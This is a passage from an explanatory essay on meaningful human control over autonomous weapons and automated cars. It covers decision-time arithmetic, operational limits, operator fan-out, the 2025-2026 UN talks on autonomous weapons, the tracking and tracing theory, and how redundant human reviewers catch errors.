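| Technical | Engineers test the radar and fix what the gun may fire at | Software tracks objects and blocks fire outside a set sector | A recorder keeps what the radar detected and when the gun fired |
| Sociotechnical | The captain trains the crew and decides when to allow automatic fire | The crew watches and can halt the gun | The crew compares the recording with what was really there |
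| Governance | The ministry reviews whether the gun is lawful | Fleet headquarters can withdraw permission for automatic fire | Investigators question those involved, and parliament can demand changes |

The measures in the last column cannot save an aircraft that the gun has already shot down, but they provide the feedback people need to control the next use. Verdiesen and colleagues connect these measures with accountability, which they define as the obligation to explain one's actions to a forum, such as a court. When they compared their framework with the control instruments of the Dutch armed forces, they found two main gaps for autonomous weapons. In a later paper on military surveillance drones, Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum relied only on what people can observe before and after a flight. A supervisor can check whether a drone stayed inside its permitted area, for example, without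 knowing how it chose its route.

The grid helps find where nobody has any control, but it does not show how much control is enough. The ship could have an entry in all nine boxes, and its crew could still have too little time to stop the gun. One entry also can't always replace another, since a parliamentary inquiry does not make up for a gun that fires at airliners.

### Whether a person has time to decide

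A person's approval is real only if it meets a simple condition:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time available

Suppose the ship's radar detects an object 3 km away, approaching at 300 metres per second, so that it will arrive in 10 seconds. The machine needs 5 seconds to track the object, aim and fire, which leaves the crew 5 seconds to decide. If a proper check takes 8 seconds, a sailor may still press "approve" in time, but only without completing the check.

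A better radar could provide the missing three seconds. The machine and the crew together need 13 seconds, so the radar would have to detect the object at 3.9 km. But the crew can easily lose that extra time. If the gun must hit the object at least 1 km away to keep debris off the ship, detecting it at 3 km leaves the crew less than 2 seconds. If two objects arrive together, one person needs 16 seconds to check both. And if most checks take 8 seconds but a few take 12, a plan based on the average will leave the crew too little time in the hardest cases.

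When there is too little time to decide once an object is approaching, people have to exercise control earlier. The captain can decide whether to allow automatic fire, in which directions and for how long. Engineers can restrict the gun to objects that are fast, low and heading for the ship. Speed alone would be a weak restriction, because an airliner cruises at roughly 250 metres per second. The captain may spend an hour on these choices before the ship enters dangerous waters, so they can be better informed than a sailor's decision in 5 seconds. But they depend on a forecast of what will fly past, and nobody will be able to correct them once an object is on its way.

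Having enough time does not guarantee control either. The F-16 pilot had many minutes to turn back, but could not see the compound through the clouds.

### What operational limits can replace

Operational limits are bounds people set in advance on where, when, how often and for how long a system may act, and what it may act on. They replace live decisions by making the events that would require them rare or impossible.

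A hypothetical armed drone searches for military vehicles. Two civilian vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre of its search area, and its software mistakes one in 200 of them for a military vehicle. In half an hour over 4 square kilometres, the drone would encounter four civilian vehicles, so it would attack one by mistake about once in 50 missions. With the same accuracy, in nine hours over 100 square kilometres, it would encounter 1,800 and attack nine. If the commander allows only one attack per mission, the drone can make at most one mistaken attack on the longer mission instead of nine.

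The calculation depends on the forecast of two vehicles an hour. If the police close a main road and divert traffic through the area, that may rise to 40 an hour. The short mission would then result in a mistaken attack on a civilian vehicle about two times in five, and nobody would know unless someone was watching the roads.

Limits on the type of target also fail when a target's status can change without its appearance changing. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and has returned to civilian use by the time of the strike. The risk is much lower with tanks, warships and military radars, which are military objectives "by nature" under the law. People are the hardest case, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded at any moment. The ICRC therefore wants a ban on autonomous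 weapons that target people.

The machine also has to stay within its limits. If an enemy jams a drone's satellite navigation, the drone may not detect that it has left its area, so designers need to decide what it does when its position is uncertain.

Limits on a weapon's use can replace direct control when people can predict what will come within those limits and the weapon can sense every fact that matters. A target such as a warship's radar in open sea comes close to meeting these conditions. A lorry in a town falls well short of them because its cargo, its driver and the people beside it may all matter and may all change. For a target like the lorry, someone has to watch and be able to intervene, or the commander has to choose another weapon.

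### How many machines one person can run

Time also limits how many machines a person can look after. Researchers in robotics call this number "fan-out", a measure that Olsen and Wood proposed in 2004. In a version that Crandall and colleagues published a year later, the formula is:

number of robots = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

Suppose a drone can fly by itself for 60 seconds before it performs too poorly, and its operator needs 15 seconds to give it new instructions. While it flies alone, she can attend to four others and return to it as the minute ends, so she can run five drones. By the same calculation, the woman with the radiators could manage six rooms, or about five if she also has to walk between them.

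The formula assumes that all the robots are alike and work independently, that each can always be left alone for the same time, that they never need help at the same moment, and that the operator switches between them instantly. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) relaxes some of these assumptions by adding the time that drones spend waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, because she has to work out what it has been doing, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. In the paper's simulation, these waits lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67 per cent, and failure to notice was the main cause. The number fell by 36 per cent even in a highly automated system in which the operator dealt only with exceptions. If the operator in the example needs another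 10 seconds to remind herself what each drone was doing, she can run three drones instead of five.

A high number also doesn't indicate good control. If engineers build a drone that can fly alone for an hour, the formula gives 241 drones for one operator, who would attend to each for 15 seconds an hour. The formula counts how many drones can operate for long enough without her attention. They may all perform well, but she would have little influence on what any of them did between those checks.

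The formula assumes that robots work independently, but the drones in a swarm coordinate with one another. An operator can therefore instruct a whole group at once, so the formula has to count groups instead of drones. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, by Adams, Hamell and Walker, examines field exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one person commanded a large swarm of air and ground robots. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit launched a $100 million prize competition for software that would let people direct swarms in plain language. Such software could shorten each interaction and so further increase the number of drones one person can control.

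How many drones one person can supervise depends more on the number of decisions per minute than on the number of aircraft. One person might reasonably supervise hundreds of drones that are photographing a forest fire, but only a few that keep finding possible targets to attack. If a swarm reports 20 possible targets in a minute and a proper check takes 8 seconds, the operator can check only seven in that minute. The other 13 have to wait, or the swarm attacks them unchecked.

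The drones in a swarm may also exchange roles. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes networks of sensors, computers and weapons in which circumstances affect which part finds a possible target, which validates it and which attacks. People cannot always determine the combination in advance. If an organisation assigns an overseer to each machine, nobody may oversee a decision that passes between three machines. It would do better to assign an overseer to each kind of decision, whichever machine is involved.

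### Teams that change their own roles

Human teams exchange roles too, often for good reasons. In *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, Naikar, Brady and colleagues (2023) criticise the many models that pair one person with one machine. They point out that many teams using many connected technologies responded to emergencies such as wildfires and the COVID-19 pandemic. They want designers to support self-organisation, in which the people and machines doing the work rearrange it as conditions change.

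Suppose a fire service has a coordinator, a helicopter pilot and an analyst who watches drone footage. Smoke grounds the helicopter, so the pilot starts watching half the footage. Then the coordinator's radio fails. The analyst sees the fire turning towards a ground crew and orders it to withdraw. The pilot could not have helped if the designers had locked each screen to one job, and the analyst could not have given the order if the rules had let only the coordinator do so.

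Naikar and colleagues therefore don't look for a single best division of work. They discuss cognitive work analysis, a method that starts from the constraints on the work instead of a fixed procedure. Naikar and Elix had earlier developed a diagram of the tasks that each person or machine could take on, given constraints such as the rules, their skills, their workload and the information they can access. The team chooses among these possibilities during the work. At the fire service, the diagram might allow either the coordinator or the analyst to order a withdrawal, but never the drones' software by itself.

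A team that can reorganise itself has more possible responses, which is an advantage under Ashby's law. But each time roles change, people can lose track of who is doing what, as the McCain's sailors did, or someone can be overloaded, as happened in Zurich. The team therefore has to announce each change, and everyone needs to be able to see who currently holds each task. Some tasks, such as approving an attack, should stay with a particular person rather than pass to whoever is free.

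Naikar and colleagues offer arguments and design concepts, not an experiment in which self-organising teams did better than teams with fixed roles. Their case is most convincing for emergencies that nobody could have planned for in detail. It is weaker for a ship's gun, because the crew cannot reorganise in ten seconds.

### Rules that tie control to circumstances

For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer that states write the rules in advance. Their 2021 paper considers three uniform policies. Under "boxed autonomy", people limit the area, time and targets, and the weapon acts alone within those limits. Under "supervised autonomy", it acts while a person watches and can stop it. Under "denied autonomy", it may not select and attack targets by itself.

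They argue that none of these forms of control suits every weapon. Boxed autonomy would permit the Harpy NG's nine-hour search. Supervised autonomy depends on a person who is alert and has time to act. Denied autonomy would rule out defences against missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part of a rule describes the mission, the place and the behaviour of the system, including how predictable it is. The "then" part sets the required human involvement, on a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

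1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects and attacks without human involvement.

The stricter levels of human control would apply by default, because people know too little about how autonomous weapons will behave. States could allow less human involvement only in exceptional cases listed in an international agreement. For example, a veto might be enough for a gun that fires only at incoming missiles, from a ship in open sea, with software that does not change during use. If the ship entered a strait with ferries nearby and airliners overhead, the exception would lapse and a person would have to approve each shot.

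Rules like this make states commit themselves before they want to use a particular weapon. But the ship example shows that the scale leaves out time. A crew that needs 8 seconds and has only 5 can't use a veto properly, so the captain's earlier decision provides nearly all the control, whatever level the rule specifies. The crew also can't check properly before approving a shot in the strait, so the captain must keep the ship out of the strait, find a way to detect objects earlier, or accept that the gun may not fire in time. The "if" part of each rule should therefore include the time condition.

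Someone also has to notice when the condition for using a form of control no longer holds. A captain will know that the ship has entered a strait, but refugees may begin to cross an empty plain without the commander knowing.

### The dispute in the UN talks

Diplomats have argued over the same choice between direct and earlier control. On 28 May 2025 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, asked whether the laws of war always require direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target. Or could people sometimes exercise control more indirectly, for instance beforehand? Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, summarises the replies:

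| Who replied | Position |
|---|---|
| Australia, Brazil, France and Germany | Direct control is not always necessary |
| Russia | Limits, testing and deactivation can also provide control, and each state should choose its own methods |
| Austria | Control is always needed, during both development and engagement |
| ICRC | People need control over the weapon's effects, but not direct physical control at all times |
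| Human Rights Watch | Control should take place at the time of attack, not long before |

France said that the operator must be able to monitor whether the weapon is working reliably, and that some situations require more direct control. Germany expected people to exercise most of their control before the weapon selects a target. Ireland listed circumstances that should affect what control is needed, such as whether civilians are present, how hard the targets are to distinguish and how predictably the system behaves. It thought a weapon in the open sea might need less direct control than one in a town.

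Human Rights Watch objected that nobody had defined "direct" and "indirect". It argued that the usefulness of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it, and that of preset limits on how far ahead they were set. It wanted control at the time of attack because the person using the weapon must weigh civilian harm against military advantage while both are changing. This argument is convincing for an attack in a town, but for the ship's gun, a strict version of the requirement would demand a judgement that nobody has time to make, and the captain's decision an hour earlier may be the best one available.

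The United States and Russia opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" because states could interpret it differently. The United States also denied that the laws of war contain any such requirement, and asked the group to set out existing rules and specific measures instead. Australia supported the phrase as a compromise but agreed that control is a means of complying with the law and not a separate duty. Like the United States, Article 36 wanted states to specify measures, but it defended the phrase as an "overarching shorthand" that needed more specific obligations to give it substance.

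The chair's draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained both the label and the measures. It provisionally stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law. States should do the following, among other things:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
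- make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

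These are largely the operational limits that can replace a live decision. They were stated without numbers, and most depend on an adjective or adverb. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers were uneasy about the word "significantly". A drone that extended its own search area from 4 to 5 square kilometres would encounter a quarter more civilian vehicles, and its operators could still call the change insignificant. The chair had also moved the phrase about human control from the section on existing law to the section on rules specific to autonomous weapons.

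### What states agreed in 2026

By July 2026 the draft no longer restricted the weapons to military objects. The ICRC asked states to restore this restriction and word it to allow only objectives that are military by nature. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep the operational limits and add the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Two days later, according to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair treated the paragraphs on human control as a package and moved their discussion to an informal meeting.

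The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. When the chair presented it the following week, he described a requirement of "control and human judgment", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye's delegate had used the same words shortly before the adoption. Neither speaker used "context-appropriate", and in their word order "human" modifies only "judgment". Because of this change, a government could now argue that software may supply the control as long as a person supplies the judgement at some point. Türkiye also said, according to a United Nations transcript from the evening of the adoption, that the wording created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control.

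Some specific measures were also dropped. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text in the last 15 hours. They reportedly removed requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, that users take ethics into account, and that a human review AI-selected military targets before an attack. The Post relied on anonymous sources, and neither government answered its questions. Austria's public statement supports part of the account. Its delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and fundamental last-minute changes by "a few delegations", without naming them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that Washington wanted flexibility in how people exercise judgement.

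If the Post is right, the United States helped remove some of the specific measures that its delegation had preferred over a general phrase a year earlier. The newspaper noted that the deleted clauses resembled the US's own 2023 policy on autonomous weapons. A government may accept a rule for its own forces without wanting it in an international text that others could hold it to.

Some of the text was kept. The chair told delegates that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgement, and Türkiye referred to a remaining paragraph on mission parameters. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the result a sufficient foundation for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress the group had made.

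The report's definition also affects how much control the rules can demand. It covers a combination of weapons and other technology capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Before the adoption, the chair explained that a weapon still counts if people give it a class of targets and it selects the individual objects. He distinguished this from giving it a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have already identified. A drone sent to find any tank in a valley would therefore fall under the definition, but one sent against a column of tanks that its planners had already identified might not, even if the planners' information was hours old.

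At the review conference in November, states gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. Jurist reports that they will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. An earlier version of the mandate referred to "prohibitions and restrictions", but Løvold writes that these words were gone from the screen by 3:30 a.m. on the last day.

### Whether "context-appropriate" can excuse any arrangement

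A critic of the phrase could object that any amount of control is appropriate to some context, so a government can always claim to have enough. Suppose an army sends a drone with no radio link over a town for nine hours to attack military vehicles. When asked about human control, its ministry replies that planners set the search area, and that this was appropriate because the enemy was jamming radio signals. If the rule were only the phrase, it would be hard to prove the ministry wrong.

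The measures in the December draft would make the excuse much harder to sustain. The ministry would have to explain how its planners could anticipate what would happen in the streets for nine hours and how they had limited the number of attacks, which would be difficult. It could more easily justify nine hours over an empty desert, as it should, because a rule that treated the town and the desert alike would be worse. But "adequately" and "timely" would still leave a government some room for excuses in cases between the two, such as farmland at harvest time. The objection is therefore right about the phrase alone and partly right once the measures are added, so each measure that states delete strengthens it.

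Dropping "context-appropriate" does not solve the problem, since "control and human judgment" doesn't specify how much control is needed either. In the 2025 consultation, Human Rights Watch suggested that the level of human control should determine whether a context is appropriate for the weapon, rather than the context determining the level of control. If the context sets the level, the captain in the busy strait might conclude that five seconds of supervision is appropriate because it is all the context allows. Under Human Rights Watch's approach, the captain would conclude that automatic fire should not be used in the strait. Human Rights Watch also doubted that weapons acceptable at sea would stay there, because armed forces and others tend to spread and misuse existing weapons.

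States could make this reversal a rule by requiring answers to a few questions before each kind of use. What could make the attack wrong after people have approved it? Who or what would detect that, and how long would they need to stop the attack? If they couldn't stop it in time, which limit would prevent the situation? For the gun in open sea, the captain can answer that an airliner might come within range, that the crew would need eight seconds to stop the attack but has only five, and that the ship therefore allows automatic fire only well away from air routes. The ministry with the drone over the town has no comparable answer. Russia repeated after the September report that states should decide for themselves which forms of control to use. Under that approach, the government that wanted to fly the drone would also judge whether its own answers were adequate.

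## Testing whether a system follows human reasons

Outsiders need a standard for checking a government's answers if the government is not to be their sole judge. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes one for weapons, cars and other machines. It applies to the whole system, meaning the machine together with the people, rules and surroundings that affect what it does. The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. The second, tracing, is that its behaviour leads back to someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to operate or monitor the machine while it runs.

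### From free will to machines

Both conditions come from a debate about free will. In 1998, the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza asked how people can be responsible for their actions if everything they do has causes. They answered that responsibility requires "guidance control", which depends on the process that leads to the action.

The process behind a person's action must respond to reasons, which means the person can recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a wide enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help but can't make himself go outside does not meet this requirement. The process must also be the person's own. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important question meets this second requirement because he chose to decide that way, so he can't blame the coin. A victim of brainwashing does not meet it because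 she never chose the process behind her actions.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from minds to machines. They argue that if a commander acts through a drone, the drone is part of the process that leads to the action, and the same two requirements apply to it.

### Tracking and tracing

They explain what responding to reasons involves by borrowing from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A working thermometer tracks the temperature because it would read differently if the room were colder. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right whenever the room is at 20, but it does not track the temperature. A system's good results so far are therefore not enough to show that it tracks human reasons.

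One example is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracking condition requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices separate people from the effects. The system has to detect the facts that matter, such as children near a target, and do what the relevant people have reason to want given those facts. It doesn't have to be perfectly reliable, but someone has to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each use.

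The tracing condition requires at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system who:

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and how its use may affect the world;
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Philosophers already used the idea of tracing for cases such as a drunk driver, who may be too drunk to make responsible decisions when she crashes. Her responsibility traces back to the moment she chose to drink, knowing she would drive.

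A system can meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. Suppose a farmer buys an alarm that uses the wolf software. The engineer who installed it knows that the software relies on snow to identify wolves and accepts that she is accountable for any dead sheep, so tracing is satisfied. But in summer the alarm fails to detect wolves on green grass, so it does not track the farmer's reason for having it.

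Conversely, a system may track human reasons even though no single person both knows its limits and expects to answer for the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. If they send it only against warships in open sea, it may track their reasons well. But because knowledge and responsibility are split, nobody may object when the commanders send it into a harder environment.

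Meeting both conditions does not make a system's use right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider both met when a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what she wants, and she is clearly to blame.

The theory also bears on the dispute over planned attacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that planners can control an attack without anyone watching its last moments, but they disagree that existing procedures are enough for future weapons, because a commander may not understand those weapons. Among other things, she would have to judge whether the weapon could follow the laws of war in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

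### From a turn of the wheel to safe roads

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore devised a "proximity scale", which arranges people and their reasons by how close they are to a particular action of the system. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, include it in their summary of a research project at Delft University of Technology. For a car, the scale might look like this:

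| Distance from the car's movement | Whose reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Driver | To turn left now |
| Near | Driver | To overtake a cyclist before the next bend |
| Middle | Driver | To be home by six |
| Far | Legislators | To keep traffic in this street below 50 km/h |
| Farthest | Society | To have safe roads |

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) distinguishes near reasons, which concern how the car carries out a plan, from distant reasons, which concern why it has that plan.

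Suppose a driver is late and tells his automated car to do 65 km/h in a street with a limit of 50, and the car obeys. A child steps into the road 30 metres ahead. The car takes one second to start braking, then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It would have stopped within about 28 metres at 50 km/h, but at 65 km/h it needs 41 metres, so it hits the child at about 45 km/h.

The car tracked the driver's wish to hurry, but not the legislators' reason for the speed limit or society's reason for wanting safe roads. It also failed to track the driver's own wish not to hit a child. A car can therefore obey every command and still fail to track its driver's reasons.

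Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would resolve this conflict against the driver. They suggest that automated cars should always follow official traffic rules and sometimes unwritten conventions too, but possibly not an individual driver's interpretation of them. "Always" seems too strict. If a lorry breaks down on a road with a solid centre line, a car that never crosses the line will wait behind the lorry until a tow truck arrives, even if the road ahead is clear. The people who painted the line wanted to prevent head-on collisions, so the car would not be tracking their reason for the rule.

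Engineers can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it drives only in a separate lane. A limit on a weapon's search area works the same way. The system as a whole can pass the test even if the car would fail it on an ordinary street.

### Scoring the people behind a car

A group that included Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, devised a method in 2019 for scoring tracing, which they called an evaluation cascade. Assessors first need to know who and what affects the car. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, break the system down into components of the vehicle and the driver so that people can follow the chain of control. Assessors then rate each person or other agent who might have a part in it, on a six-point scale with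 a maximum of 5, for four aspects:

- exerting operational control, for example by steering;
- human involvement;
- the ability to understand and use the system;
- the ability to understand one's moral responsibility for it.

For each aspect, the assessors keep only the highest rating. They then work down the list and replace any figure that is higher than the one before it with that lower figure. The result is:

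tracing score = the lowest of the four highest ratings

Santoni de Sio and colleagues summarise a case in which either a person or the software could drive the car. The car scored 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement, and 2 for each kind of understanding, so its final score was 2 out of 5. To raise that score, the designers would have had to improve both someone's understanding of the system and someone's understanding of their own responsibility, rather than the steering.

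The score therefore indicates the weakest aspect. A car that scores 4 is not twice as controllable as one that scores 2. The score also does not measure tracking or predict how often either car will crash.

Keeping the highest rating for each aspect creates a further problem. Suppose assessors rate a driver and a software engineer as follows:

| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Highest | Carried down |
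|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Involvement | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding of the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding of own responsibility | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The car scores 4 out of 5, even though the driver barely understands the system and the engineer barely recognises any responsibility for it. The method therefore gives a good score to the same gap that existed between the programmers and the commanders. A rule closer to the original condition would take the lower of each person's last two ratings, then use the higher of the two results. Under this rule, both people would score 1, so the car would also score 1.

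Low ratings for drivers' understanding are plausible. Eleven Dutch driving examiners told the Delft researchers that nobody was, or felt, responsible for making sure drivers understood their cars' assistance features. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites research in which drivers took 2 to 26 seconds to take over from automation. At 100 km/h, a car covers 56 metres in 2 seconds and 722 metres in 26.

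Calvert's 2025 paper aims to make the theory usable beyond cars. It reviews work on weapons, driving and healthcare, derives general principles, and builds a framework for any autonomous system. The framework divides a system into parts and matches them with the people, organisations and processes that influence them, from the nearest to the most distant. Calvert points out that an earlier framework for weapons included no human except the operator. The paper also describes how control over automated cars can improve over time, as designers and regulators deliberately change the car or its rules from a distance and drivers become better at using it through training and experience. The framework is a synthesis of existing literature, so it still needs trials on real systems to show whether it helps people find gaps they would otherwise miss.

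### What drivers felt and what they did

Researchers can also ask people whether they feel in control and compare their answers with their behaviour. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes such a study with 24 drivers aged 23 to 36, mostly students and academics. The drivers wore virtual reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car kept to 50 km/h automatically, so they could only steer. On each drive of about 1.4 km, they overtook slower vehicles while facing oncoming traffic.

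On every automated drive, the car failed without warning and headed for a motorcyclist, whom it would hit unless the driver intervened. The drivers had been told that the automation might make such mistakes. The researchers compared two ways of sharing the steering. In "haptic shared control", the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time. In "traded control", a firm enough push gave the driver sole control, and the automation gradually took over again once the driver had relaxed for more than a second. Each person drove once without automation and then four times in each mode, in random order.

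After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. Five were based on three of the four properties of controllable systems that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived from tracking and tracing. The researchers' other measures included reaction times, steering forces, the smoothness of the path and how close the car came to a collision.

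Shared control did better on several of these measures. Drivers reacted faster, used less maximum force, intervened more often and had more time left before a possible collision. This confirmed four of the eight differences the researchers had predicted. However, the researchers used different signals in the two modes to detect drivers' reactions and interventions, so part of the difference in these two measures may come from the method.

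The links between behaviour and feelings were much weaker. Only one of 15 predictions held: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. All five predictions about the feeling of control failed. For one of them, the link ran in the opposite direction, and slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control.

George and colleagues considered whether drivers who felt in control had become complacent, but that doesn't fit the shared mode, where drivers both reacted faster and reported more control. Another possibility is that late reactions require larger corrections, and that these feel more like control. The finding may also be a coincidence. If none of the 15 predicted links existed, and the tests were independent, at least one would still look significant more than half the time. The result about feeling understood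 survives a standard correction for this, but the one about reaction times does not. With only 24 drivers, the study may also have missed real links.

The study suggests that people's sense of control is a poor guide to how they will perform, but it does not establish that slow drivers feel more in control. The result about feeling understood should also be interpreted cautiously, because the automation followed a path the researchers had recorded beforehand and never adapted to the driver. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning may be enough to make drivers feel understood. A manufacturer could therefore improve its ratings without making its car track anyone's reasons any better. The researchers also warn that people may report feeling in control when they have little real ability to affect what happens.

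### When reasons conflict

The theory's most obvious weakness is that it does not say whose reasons should prevail. A manufacturer could declare its car under control by counting only the reasons the car already follows as relevant. The car that did 65 km/h would count as under control if the driver's hurry were the only relevant reason. Kozlovski (2025) examines this problem in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, and in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the theory.

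Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that choosing the relevant reasons is a moral judgement, and that people can agree on the theory while disagreeing about a particular car. The later Delft paper calls the choice largely a matter for society, which nobody can or should settle once and for all. Leaving the choice open in this way is reasonable, but it makes a bare statement that a system "tracks human reasons" almost useless. A useful statement names the reasons, for example "this car follows the speed limit even when its driver is in a hurry". Others can then check whether it is true and argue separately about whether it is enough.

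People outside the chain of design and use are in a weaker position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list operators, designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers as those whose reasons a system might track. A pedestrian's wish to cross safely then counts only if one of these people adopts it. Traffic law usually ensures this for pedestrians, but people living under the path of a foreign drone have no legislators to do the same for them.

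### Being followed and being in control

A considerate man turns his music down when he sees that the woman next door wants to sleep. He responds to her reasons, and he would behave differently if she were having a party. But she does not control him, because she could do nothing if he stopped caring. Critics of the theory can argue that people likewise do not control a machine that tracks human reasons if nobody can stop or change it.

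Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply in part that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to take steps to prevent harm. That would answer the objection, but their formal definition of tracing mentions only understanding. A regulator could understand a car perfectly and accept responsibility for it without being able to take it off the road. The cascade has a separate rating for operational control, but someone who understands very little can receive the highest rating.

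A self-driving car can follow human reasons even when its driver can't intervene. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) warn against overrating human control and point out that drunk driving would not be a problem for a self-driving car. A drunk passenger who can't override the car has lost control over it, but the engineers who can change its software and the officials who can withdraw its permit still have control.

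The theory would be stronger with an explicit third condition, that someone must be able to change the system's behaviour soon enough to prevent the harm. The officials might need a month to withdraw the permit. A month is soon enough if the car brakes a little late in heavy rain and the dry season has just begun, but much too late if the car has started to ignore red lights.

### Judgements and measurements

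The cascade turns assessors' opinions into numbers, and its developers acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. If one assessor gives the best-informed person a 2 for understanding the system and another gives the same person a 3, the car's final score may differ by a point even though the car is the same. Most people trust driving tests, which also rely on judgement, but driving examiners watch someone drive. The Delft researchers acknowledge that most applications of their framework have been desk studies and simulations.

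Several assessors could rate the same cars independently to find out how far they agree. Even if they agreed, they might all share a mistaken view of what drivers understand, so researchers could also put drivers of high-scoring and low-scoring cars through the same silent failure in a simulator. If the drivers of high-scoring cars did no better, the score would be a poor measure of those drivers' control, although it might still reflect what engineers or regulators could do.

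Tracking allows a more direct test, because it concerns what a system would do if something were different. Engineers could run a car through the same simulated street repeatedly, changing one thing. The car should slow down for a child at the kerb, and much less often for a rubbish bin of the same height. If it slows for the child in 95 runs out of 100 and for the bin in 90, it is probably responding mainly to height, as the wolf software responded to snow. Engineers could also lower the speed limit, or have the driver ask for more speed, and see which the car follows. People would still have to decide which changes should matter, but they could measure whether the car responds to them instead of relying on impressions.

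## Whether more overseers mean more control

When an automated system still makes errors, such as a car that fails to slow down for a child in five out of 100 simulated runs, organisations often have a person watch it, and then have another person check the first. How much this helps depends on whether the overseers miss the same errors, and whether each works less hard because the others are there.

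### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Suppose three radiologists read every head scan at a hospital, looking for bleeding in the brain. Each misses 10 per cent of the bleeds, and a patient gets treatment if any one of them spots it. If their misses are independent, meaning that one radiologist missing a bleed doesn't change the chance that the others miss it, then the share of bleeds missed by all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Out of 1,000 patients with a bleed, one would go untreated, compared with 100 if a single radiologist read the scans.

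Now suppose that a fifth of each radiologist's misses have a cause common to all three, such as a patient who moved and blurred the image. The common cause hides 2 per cent of bleeds from everyone, and each radiologist misses another 8 per cent for separate reasons. All three then miss 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2 per cent, which is twenty times as many as before. In general, if m is each reviewer's miss rate, s is the share of those misses with a common cause and n is the number of reviewers:

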